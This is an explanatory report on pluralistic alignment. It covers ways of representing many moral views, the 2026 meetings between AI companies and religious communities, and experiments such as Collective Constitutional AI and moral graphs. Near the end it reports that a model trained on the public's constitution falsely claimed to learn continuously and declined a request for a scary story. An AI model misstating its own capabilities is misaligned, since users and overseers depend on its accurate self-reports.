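Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The model would tell the woman about the law, palliative care, and what religious and secular people say for and against an assisted death.

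Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give two measures for a reply that lists several views. Coverage is the share of people's views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views and the model lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. A model could raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible, but this would lower its validity.

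One of the views in dispute is that the assistant shouldn't tell the woman how to apply. An Overton reply can include this view but can't follow it if it also explains how to apply. Somebody also has to set the threshold for a reasonable answer, and if the threshold is too low, the model will present fringe views as serious rivals to well-supported ones.

A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the woman says she is Catholic and asks what her Church teaches, she gets Catholic teaching, and a humanist gets a humanist reply. This suits people who know which tradition they want to hear from. It is less useful to a woman who was raised Catholic and is no longer sure, and it doesn't determine what the model should say to someone who mentions no tradition. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a reply can change in response to the word "Catholic" without becoming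 accurate, and it may just become a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of the population would tell the woman how to apply, the model tells seven out of ten such patients and refuses the other three. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it leaves to chance which dying patients get an answer. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

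These aims can conflict, so a developer can't simply ask for "pluralism". Research has covered them unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views defined success. None tested whether a model's answers covered the range of reasonable views within a subgroup, such as the members of one religion.

### The weighted average and the fear of mixing

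In September 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, where ChatGPT's morals came from. Altman replied that it should reflect a "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view". According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he had just said that he didn't want to call it an average, so the phrase may have been a slip. But many people find the idea of averaging moral views natural.

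If the three communities' wishes are scored from 0, for telling the woman nothing, to 10, for explaining everything, and the humanists are at 10, the hospice workers at 2 and the church at 0, the average is 4. In practice, this might be a vague remark about "options" without details, which none of them asked for. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an equally weighted average also depends on how the perspectives are divided. If the humanists split into two associations with identical views, the average rises to 5.5 although nobody has changed their mind.

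Weighting by population prevents that trick, but the developer must still decide which population to use. Altman named OpenAI's users for now and eventually all of humanity, and the two groups may differ widely on assisted dying.

An accurate average can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer a certain answer. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match the overall figure of 50%, though it could in effect give Catholics the humanist answer and vice versa.

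When Carlson pressed him on particular cases, Altman departed from the idea of averaging humanity's views. Asked about Africans who oppose gay marriage, he said the AI shouldn't tell users with that belief that they are wrong, and that he should be able to keep his own views too. On assisted dying, he was thinking aloud and reserved the right to change his mind, but he could imagine ChatGPT telling terminally ill people what their country's law allows and why they might not want assisted dying, without advocating it. That policy follows local law, whereas a single average of humanity's views would give the same answer everywhere.

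Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's Oversight Board, objects to AI mixing traditions. He warned in The Korea Times that AI may homogenise them by pulling them toward the middle or even favouring Western religions. He said a living tradition can absorb outside ideas organically, while AI "just throws it all together". The important difference seems to be who chooses what to combine. Buddhist teachers and followers could decide what to take from local religion as Buddhism spread through Japan, but no Buddhist makes that decision when a model blends Buddhist and Christian advice to a dying woman.

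Some evidence supports the fear of homogenisation. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using questions from international opinion surveys. They measured the distance between each model's spread of answers and a country's, with zero meaning identical. One version of Google's Gemma was 0.33 from the Japanese answers before this training and 0.51 after. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, so the trained model was about twice as far from Japanese opinion as Americans were. Nearly all the models they tested moved in the same direction, and their answers became less varied.

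These were small or early models, however, and multiple-choice surveys don't test whether a model can explain a tradition well. The results show a narrowing of opinion, not the blending of doctrines that worries Carozza. Some Hindu chatbot users, though, have complained that the answers flatten their religion.

Keeping the traditions apart would meet part of his objection. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a main model draws on several smaller ones that each represent a community. But another model then has to merge their contributions into one reply, and it can mix the traditions together again at that step. A model that tries hard to keep Catholics and Buddhists distinct may also exaggerate their differences. An alternative to averaging is to find something everyone can accept. A caterer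 who has to feed Jews, Muslims and Hindus, for example, may cook lentils, which usually suit all three. The woman's question is difficult because it has no answer that would suit everyone in this way.

### Asking for reasons

One response to these problems is that developers collect the wrong kind of information. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a ranking of options doesn't show why someone ranked them that way. The data look the same whether a person puts career before family out of ambition or because of pressure from others. Written principles can include reasons, but plain text doesn't determine how the principles relate to each other. An assistant told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that she learns, or explain only the concepts.

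Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another, without laying down which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- The model can admit only values of a suitable type, such as those that form part of living well. "Acquiring wealth" would fail if the person wants money only as a means to something else.
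- It can require a link to practice, for instance that a community really accepts a norm and didn't merely write it down.
- It can test whether a value or norm does the job such things exist to do, such as letting people with different interests live together on terms they can justify to one another.
- It can ask whether a new value improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person may explain when each should win.

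Knowing why each group objects could change the result in the woman's case. In a poll, the hospice workers' "no" and the church's "no" count the same. But the hospice workers object to taking part, and might accept a reply that states the law and describes palliative care but doesn't help with the application. If they did, the majority would favor informing her. The church would still object, because it believes she has no right to end her life, however the reply is worded.

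But asking for reasons also creates the discursive dilemma. If the developer had asked only for a yes or no, it would have received a clear two-to-one vote against. Because it also asked about the premises, it learns of the contradiction, and a thick model doesn't by itself determine which vote should prevail. The developer is still better off knowing about the conflict, because it can go back to the communities and ask them about it.

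The restrictions may also be less neutral than they look. Edelman and colleagues discuss how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and they treat "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological slogan like "pro-choice" and "pro-life". An interviewer might well find compassion or honesty behind it. But for some believers obedience to scripture is itself the value, and a procedure that keeps asking until it finds a different one would misrepresent them. Religious traditions also have their own ways of reasoning from principles to cases, such as the rulings of rabbis and Islamic jurists, and a developer could ask how those work before imposing a new format. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. One is an experiment that arranges people's values in a "moral graph".

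### What users must remain able to choose

An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, raises a problem that better data about values wouldn't solve. Even a model that draws carefully on many traditions reconciles them before the user sees anything. The reply may be wise and balanced, but the user hasn't weighed the traditions herself. People who repeatedly leave this work to an assistant may lose the ability to do it, and then a wide choice of traditions is worth little to them. The essay concludes that a developer needs a theory "of the chooser" rather than a theory of the good life. Such a theory would state what the developer's users must remain able to do for themselves.

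This gives a developer a goal when the communities' answers conflict. The assistant could explain the law and then, before setting out any arguments, ask the woman what she is most afraid of and whose judgement she trusts. It could name the points on which a priest and a humanist would disagree and leave them open. Traditions have long experience of teaching people to judge for themselves, and the essay argues that Anthropic should have asked the communities about this as well as about Claude's character.

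Autonomy isn't neutral, however. According to the essay, it can't be just one of the many values a model weighs, because the others only matter to someone who can choose. That comes close to the premise that the user's choice governs, which the church in the example rejects. Families who make medical decisions together might also object. A narrower version could win wider support, since a person can value the ability to judge without believing that every choice is permissible. The Catholic Church, for example, forbids assisted dying but also teaches that faith must be free. The Church and humanists could both want the woman to think clearly about her death, for different reasons, and Rawls would recognise this as an overlapping consensus. They would still disagree about whether to tell her how to apply.

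The theory of the chooser also lacks a test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the essay's author that the company hadn't measured whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it. A single conversation couldn't show this, so researchers would need to follow users for months and compare how well they reason about a hard decision without the assistant. They would first have to agree with the communities on what counts as reasoning well about death.

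## Reports of meetings between AI companies and religious communities

In late March 2026, about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business met with Anthropic for two days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*, a summary of a Washington Post report. The topics included users at risk, how Claude should respond to people who are grieving, and whether an AI could be a "child of God".

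Developers met religious groups several more times that year. The public accounts of these meetings are mainly participants' interviews, organisers' press releases and Anthropic's own announcement, so nearly all come from hosts or invited participants.

### Anthropic's dialogues

Anthropic ran the March meeting itself. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes how the company found two of the guests. Anthropic emailed Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics. It reached Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, through a friend of a friend after asking for names.

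Green was clearly invited through a referral, and is the sort of person usually invited that way. The other guests who spoke to the press were Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, and Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads an initiative on ethics and AI at the University of Notre Dame. All four work either near the company or on the ethics of AI. The full group may have been more varied, since reporters tend to quote the people who are easiest to find.

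Sullivan told the Associated Press, in the story The Korea Times carried, that Anthropic's staff began her meeting by explaining their models in lay terms, and the guests then responded. The discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Starting with an explanation makes sense, because people who know how a model is made can ask for more than a change of wording. But it also means the company decides which options its guests hear about.

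The guests understood they were there to help refine Claude's constitution. Green thought Anthropic had given up on writing a rule for every case and wanted to give the model a good disposition instead. He also thought the company would try religious ideas or techniques if they improved the model's behaviour. Anthropic likewise says it wants to learn how good character forms, and that it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition.

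Asking how character forms avoids much of the conflict between traditions. A Catholic and a humanist who disagree about assisted dying may well agree that people become honest through practice and good company. The question also partly answers Webb Keane's complaint that companies treat religion as a rule book. But advice on how character forms doesn't determine what Claude should say to a dying woman who asks how to apply for an assisted death. If the dialogues cover only moral formation, Anthropic will decide the disputed cases by itself.

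Some of the March sessions were friendlier than others, and Green called some of them "a little bit more awkward". He said everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but they also wondered what to do with the information afterwards. His remark suggests that nobody had decided beforehand whether the guests should produce principles, examples, test questions or something else. Scientific American reports that Anthropic later became better at running the discussions and getting coherent results from them.

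The magazine also reports that the discussions expanded to more traditions in late April, at a meeting with participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. This may have been the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant, which another organisation convened in New York on 30 April, rather than Anthropic's own meeting. Anthropic attended that roundtable, as did bodies from all five traditions. If the magazine meant that roundtable, less is publicly known about Anthropic's own multi-faith dialogues than the article suggests.

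By 19 May, Anthropic reported meeting scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from "more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups". This figure counts groups and is separate from the 15 or so people, all Christians, who came in March. Anthropic didn't list the groups, so readers can't tell whether it counted Catholics and Baptists as two groups or one. The guests were not necessarily sent by their groups. Anthropic calls them "thinkers and practitioners" and doesn't claim that they speak for anyone, so no community is accountable for what they said.

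Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Scientific American's article mentions fees or travel costs. Whether Anthropic pays its guests will affect who comes, because a professor can usually spare two days for an unpaid meeting, but a parish volunteer who sits with bereaved families after work might not be able to.

Next, Anthropic plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and to move on to how AI affects work and the distribution of power.

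### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant is a series of roundtables meant to produce a shared statement of principles. Joanna Shields, who co-chairs it, told the Associated Press that she wanted norms that companies would abide by. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, organises the roundtables. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the alliance dates from 2018 and works with religious leaders on extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Shields is a former Google and Facebook executive who became the UK's first minister for internet safety. She now runs Precognition, the alliance's partner in the project. Precognition is a London firm that advises businesses and governments on AI, so its clients could include the kind of company that the covenant is meant to restrain.

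Accounts of the itinerary differ, partly because newspapers shortened the list of cities and partly because the plan changed. In early May The Indian Express mentioned future meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities (2026), in its release on the New York meeting, also listed Paris, Bengaluru and Singapore, and expected to visit all six cities during 2026. *Next Round of the Faith-AI Covenant Global Initiative to Convene in Paris* (2026), which the alliance published in late June, also listed Rome. By October the final meeting had been moved to 2027, according to *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM.

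The most recent report, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026), announced on 3 December that the fourth roundtable would take place in Singapore the next day. It listed only New York, Paris and Kenya as earlier locations.

| City | Place in the plan | Status at 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Opening roundtable | Held on 30 April |
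| Paris | On the list from May | Held on 26 June |
| Nairobi | On the list from May | Held on 13 October |
| Singapore | On the list from May | Announced for 4 December |
| Beijing | On the list from May | Not among the meetings held |
| Bengaluru | On the list from May | Not among the meetings held |
| Rome | On the list by late June | Not among the meetings held |
| Abu Dhabi | Final summit, first planned for 2026 | Postponed to 2027 |

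The alliance's six further cities are on three continents, or four if New York is included, although its May release described them as "across six continents". None of the meetings is in Latin America or Oceania.

Shortened lists also give a false picture of who attended. The Indian Express named five of the religious bodies at the New York meeting, none of them Catholic, Muslim or Buddhist. The organisers' list has about a dozen, including the Archdiocese of Newark, the New York Board of Rabbis, a mosque called Masjid Muhammad and Won Buddhism of Manhattan. At least five were Christian, and the mosque was the only Muslim body. OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profit organisations also attended.

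The alliance published one list of participants the day before the Paris meeting and another four days after it. The later list, *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience* (2026), adds the Holy See, the Latter-day Saints, the Sikhs and the Baha'is. It is better evidence of attendance because it names people who had actually come. It includes ten religious bodies, none of them Hindu. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services sent representatives. Elder Metropolitan Emmanuel of Chalcedon, a senior Orthodox bishop, and the group AI Safety Connect had helped to gather the participants, so here too the selection depended heavily on existing contacts.

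Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) lists the All Africa Conference of Churches and the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya among the participants in Nairobi. WAM mentions Christian, Muslim and interfaith networks and African technology organisations, but names no developer of a leading model. WAM's *Kenya to host third round of Faith–AI Compass Covenant meetings tomorrow* (2026) reports that Mustafa Ali was one of the chairs. He heads the Global Network of Religions for Children, whose forum on child welfare in Abu Dhabi drew some 800 people in person and online. Berkley Center's *Religious Responsibilities and Action for Children* reports that the forum ended with an Abu Dhabi Declaration. The Faith–AI Compass Covenant seems to be developing in the same way, with large interfaith gatherings leading to a text that everybody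 can sign.

*Why faith leaders must be at the table*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, argued for the Nairobi meeting on the grounds that models answer less accurately in Swahili and other African languages, and that their training data rarely covers African traditional religions adequately. The second criticism also applies to the meeting's guest list. None of the bodies that WAM and Christian Daily International describe belongs to a traditional African religion, although these religions have priests and healers whom organizers could invite.

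The alliance's releases on New York and Paris name partners and supporters but no funder, so it is unclear from them who paid for the Paris meeting, held at Le Bristol, a luxury hotel. The United Arab Emirates, which is prominent throughout, will host the final summit, and Dana Humaid, the alliance's chief executive, has said that the Emirati example guided the covenant from the start. WAM describes this example as heavy investment in AI combined with religious moderation and interfaith dialogue. None of this shows that the Emirates paid for the meetings. But participants would have good reason to ask who did, because the country invests in AI and has its own ideas about which kinds of religion count as moderate.

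The New York meeting was closed to the public. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* reports that it followed the Chatham House rule, as the Minerva Dialogues do. So far, the public has only the organisers' descriptions of the themes. The covenant is due in Abu Dhabi. The alliance's Paris release describes it as shared principles and voluntary commitments, which are weaker than norms that companies must follow.

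A principle about human dignity would also be hard to apply to assisted dying, because both sides of that debate appeal to dignity. Diana Gerson, a rabbi who took part in the New York meeting, similarly said that religious communities have different priorities.

Some discussions have been more specific. In Nairobi, participants considered AI tools that could translate extremist recruitment material into Swahili, Somali and coastal dialects. A developer could test for this within a week by asking its model for such translations and counting how often it complies. Religious leaders in Mombasa could supply realistic phrases that engineers in San Francisco wouldn't know. WAM doesn't report that any company agreed to run such a test.

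### The Vatican's channels

The Catholic Church had been talking to technology companies for years before these meetings began. Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest, founded the Minerva Dialogues, a private annual gathering in Rome. According to Christian Today, participants have included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have also visited Pope Francis privately. Bishop Paul Tighe, an organiser of the dialogues, says their continuity has created "a context of friendship".

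Friendships between religious leaders and AI executives may be very useful, since a bishop who has known an executive for years can phone him when something goes wrong. But an outsider can't trace any decision to such a call.

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a public document from a conference that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, held in February 2020. IBM, Microsoft and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization signed it, and Cisco joined in 2024. Investor.bg's *Ще зачита ли изкуственият интелект правата на хората?*, a Bulgarian summary of a Financial Times article, describes how Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it with the technology companies at the Vatican in January 2023. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia worried that states would use automated borders to restrict refugees' freedom. The Islamic jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah asked who should be responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

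These concerns are specific, whereas the charter offers six ethical principles. Fortune (2020) reported that campaigners had criticised earlier statements of AI principles as too vague because they avoided explicit bans on uses such as facial recognition in government surveillance. The same objection applies to the Rome Call, since a company can endorse transparency and inclusion without deciding whether to sell software to a border agency. The Call has kept attracting signatories for several years, which is one part of durability, but it is much harder to tell whether it still affects decisions.

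On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a letter of about 40,000 words on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Scientific American, its argument is mainly about power. The pope wants AI "disarmed", by which he means freed from the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. He objects to companies imposing algorithmic power from above without openness, but he doesn't reject the technology itself. He didn't need a developer's invitation to give these views, and they are publicly attributed to him, unlike comments made under the Chatham House rule.

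Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation. The Korea Times quotes him as saying of the moral questions about AI, "These are not questions a lab can answer." He added that religious traditions had carried them for millennia. Taken literally, this is a larger concession than the company's procedures reflect. Anthropic consults people who have thought about these questions for longer, but it still decides what goes into Claude's constitution, so in practice a lab does answer them. The encyclical's objection to unilateral power applies to this arrangement even if Anthropic listens well.

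Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican, and the Associated Press describes Microsoft's religious outreach as vigorous. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* that in September 2026 the American bishops set up a task force on AI and engaged both technology leaders and lawmakers. A task force could give a company a permanent counterpart in the Church, which Catholic influence through personal friendships had not provided.

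### Preparing communities to take part

Most congregations will never hear from an AI company, but some programmes try to prepare them anyway. In October 2025 AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, announced a project to produce teaching materials for clergy, including discussion guides, short videos and reading lists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) names the project's funder as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. The pilot year covers non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle.

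The project also plans a website that points people to public consultations, so a congregation that understands AI could write to a regulator without waiting for a developer to invite it. Training in AI might also keep congregations from asking for too little, as Arnstein's housewives did. To do that, the materials would have to explain how developers train and test their models, not just discuss whether pastors should write sermons with ChatGPT.

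Notre Dame has made a larger effort among Christians. Heinzekehr reports in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI rapid response grants* that the university's institute gave more than $800,000 to 12 organisations, chosen from over 160 applicants. The Lilly Endowment, a large American foundation, funded the grants. Recipients use a framework called DELTA, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency.

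Eight of the 12 grants went to schools or to a parish with a school, mostly for curricula and teacher training. One California high school is running a student competition, and the National Association of Evangelicals is preparing resources for pastors. These projects aim to change how Christians use and discuss AI, and none puts them in contact with an AI developer. The projects could still help in a few years if a company wants to consult teachers who have watched teenagers use chatbots.

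The same few people and organisations appear on both sides of this work. Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, and Sullivan, who directs the Notre Dame institute, both advised Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute paid for the first project and took part in the covenant's Paris roundtable. A company that consults five organisations may therefore be hearing from one circle of acquaintances, though such overlap is bound to occur at first in a small field, and these people know more about the subject than most clergy.

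### Whether the meetings are ethics-washing

Critics suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or trying to appear serious about morality to improve their reputation. Green denies this. He found Anthropic sincere, and he argues that religious thinkers would quickly notice pretence and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. Cootsona remembers staff admitting that the questions had become too big for them. McGuire and Sullivan were also convinced of Anthropic's sincerity, and Sullivan thought it engaged with religion more rigorously than other technology companies she had talked to.

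Their testimony deserves weight because they attended the meetings and the critics, as far as the reports show, did not. But it concerns only the staff they met. A company can assign its most thoughtful employees to a dialogue while other people decide what to train and when to release it, even if everyone involved is sincere. The backlash Green describes also depends on the guests finding out what happened to their advice.

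Carissa Véliz, who studies AI ethics at Oxford, suggests judging companies by what they do and looking at what their business model rewards, whatever their executives intend. On that view, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative than any number of dialogues. The company had said it would not let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, which put it in conflict with a powerful customer. Its outreach to religious leaders came afterward, and a cynic could say that by then it wanted respectable friends.

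Véliz also worries that religious language makes AI harder to discuss rationally and gives leaders more power to demand obedience. The talk of a chatbot as a "child of God" partly supports this concern, but a theologian may be best placed to tell a company that the phrase is wrong.

Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison with American religious groups, sees "some aspect of PR" in the outreach. But he also thinks that companies are recognising a moral duty, though late, and that some of their people are asking honest questions. This seems the most plausible account of the companies' motives, but what the meetings achieve remains an open question.

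Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, thinks the meetings are a distraction at best. In her view, Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered there were none, and turned to religion to deal with the grey areas. Her history may be right, but it doesn't show that consulting religious people is a bad response to grey areas, which philosophers and judges also deal with.

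The charge of distraction is more serious, and hard to test. It would be true if churches that might have pressed for regulation settled for talks with companies instead. The American bishops have engaged lawmakers as well as technology leaders, and AI and Faith plans to direct congregations towards public consultations as part of its project, so at least some religious bodies are combining dialogue with involvement in public policy. Shields's remark that regulation "can't keep up" lends Chowdhury some support, because it presents dialogue as a remedy for slow laws.

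Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that asking how to make AI systems good assumes that companies will build them. Baker wants people to discuss whether they should. Anthropic's dialogues are open to this criticism because discussing Claude's character takes Claude's existence for granted. Yet the guests could apparently raise some questions about use, such as whether young children should have chatbots at all. The better test of whether Anthropic is listening would be how it responds when guests oppose a use. If a group of teachers and clergy told it to keep chatbots away from eight-year-olds, it would have to do something harder than revising wording, which is to change a product.

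### Looking for a change in the models

The Indian Express says that many religious and ethics leaders helped to make Claude's constitution. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, before the spring meetings that readers might easily assume the newspaper means. The company says that it sought comments from people of different fields and traditions while writing the document, and that the later dialogues grew out of those exchanges. Its announcement doesn't identify the earlier advisers or the passages they influenced.

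Anthropic says only that it hopes the later meetings "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. The one concrete result it describes is an experiment with a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments during a task, an idea that came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Anthropic does not credit any sentence of the constitution to a religious participant in its announcement, and the alliance reports no change to any company's model in its releases on New York and Paris. The Associated Press concluded in May that it was unclear how far companies were acting on what they heard.

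Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their specifications, so if either credits a revision to one of these meetings, anyone can compare the new text with the old. But a new sentence about grief, for example, might not change Claude's replies to a mourner much.

Participants like Sullivan and Green are good witnesses to who was admitted, how the meeting ran and what the mood was like. Sullivan could see that the staff were curious, and Green could tell when a session was awkward. But they couldn't see what the engineers did with their suggestions afterwards. A company could tell its guests by sending them a list of their suggestions, noting whether each one changed the specification, the training data, a test or a product rule, or why it changed nothing. The Chatham House rule would allow this, since the list needn't say who suggested what.

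## Experiments that turn people's stated values into model behaviour

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a language model on rules that members of the public had written and voted on. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it was the first model trained this way. They published the statements, the votes and the finished constitution, so readers can trace where in the process a person's statement was changed or dropped. Anthropic's announcement about its 2026 dialogues with religious groups includes no comparable records.

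### Voting on statements

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race because the company's tools didn't track it, and they didn't match by religion. They accepted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had brought in a lot of spam. A large minority of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, so the sample represents people who already followed the subject.

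The participants used Polis, an online tool where users see one short statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start with, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic was already using to train Claude. There was no discussion between participants. Each cast about 38 votes, for a total of 38,252. The table shows what happened to the statements they wrote.

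| Stage | What remained | How the researchers got there |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants wrote them |
| Moderation | 275 statements | They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and anything irrelevant or unintelligible |
| Selection | 95 ideas | They took the statements with the broadest agreement until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | They combined similar statements and turned each result into an instruction |

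The researchers removed three quarters of the statements during moderation. Many were duplicates, but others were removed as "irrelevant", based on a judgement about what a constitution can do. The researchers took out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and a request that it keep up with current events because a constitution can't supply news. Both are sensible requests about the product, which is a different entry point, but the experiment had no way to pass them on.

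To choose among the 275 survivors, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two, A and B, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the share of group A that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of group B that agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that everyone in group A accepted would still fail if fewer than 72.3% of group B accepted it. In a simple majority vote, by contrast, the larger group could win whenever it was united.

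*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and for small communities this is right. Suppose one group has 386 members, the size of the smaller group in the experiment, and twenty of them, all from the same church, reject a statement that 95% of everybody else accepts. The score drops from 0.90 to 0.86, and the statement still goes into the constitution. The measure protects a minority only if the minority is large enough, and votes differently enough across the whole list of statements, for the software to identify it as a group.

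The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas from the public, the same number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched the number so that their unmodified training method would be likely to work, not because they thought a rule needed that much agreement. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, the public's would have been longer too. More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cutoff.

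Some statements were left out because few people liked them, including "AI should be an ordained minister". Others were left out because the two groups disagreed. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and the researchers dropped both. Dropping both favours neither group, but it leaves the model to decide which value comes first.

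The public's constitution has no principle about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, which is its most important omission for religious communities. Anthropic's own constitution had four such principles, and the researchers had put the statement "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" to the public vote. A developer that followed the advice of a thousand Americans and replaced its staff's text with the public's would have removed the principles most likely to help a Buddhist in Thailand.

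Merging similar statements also lost some of what participants had said. One participant wrote that the AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", and should always stick with facts. The researchers combined this with a similar statement into an instruction to prefer facts to opinion. This left out the concern for all, which would have helped the man whose father died on Tuesday more than the preference for facts.

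Each statement then had to be reworded as a comparison, because in constitutional AI a model picks whichever of two replies better fits a principle. The rule that the AI should not be threatening or aggressive became an instruction to choose the reply that was "least threatening or aggressive". A threatening reply can satisfy that instruction if the other reply is worse.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: one used the public's and the other, the standard model, used Anthropic's. The public's model scored 72.3% on a general knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which has its own principle in the public's constitution but not in Anthropic's.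 Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The standard model was 22 Elo points ahead on harmlessness, which by the usual formula means raters would prefer it in about 53 of 100 comparisons.

The researchers also compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. For every political group from very conservative to very liberal, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the standard one, even though a cross-section of Americans had written its constitution. It seems to have declined more of the survey questions, probably because so many of its principles called for impartiality. The result isn't necessarily a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial assistant, but it shows that a model can follow people's rules without reflecting their opinions.

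It is less certain whether the model followed the public's rules, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. The researchers did publish some sample replies, but they had written the prompts to bring out differences between the models. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model told one, but the public's model declined, in keeping with a principle that favours the least scary reply. When they asked whether the models could learn new things, the standard model correctly said that it couldn't, while the public's model claimed to be learning continuously, apparently because of the participants' principle that an AI should learn from its mistakes.

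According to its documentation, Anthropic developed the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, with a new principle on respect for disability rights that came from the experiment.

### Asking what lies behind a slogan

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, thought the vote had collected the wrong material. Under one of the public's principles, the model should choose the reply with "the most good qualities", which could justify almost anything. Part of their criticism is unfair, because they list "The AI should not give advice" among the values the vote produced, although Huang and colleagues had rejected it for lack of support. But vagueness is a real weakness of a method that favours statements nobody objects to.

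Their alternative is the moral graph, an early attempt at the "thick" representation of values that Edelman and others later argued for. They recruited 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot:

- a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do;
- a parent wants to know how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework;
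- someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what an assistant should consider in its answer. If the participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what a person pays attention to when living by a particular value, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, and the researchers had 85 different values after merging duplicates.

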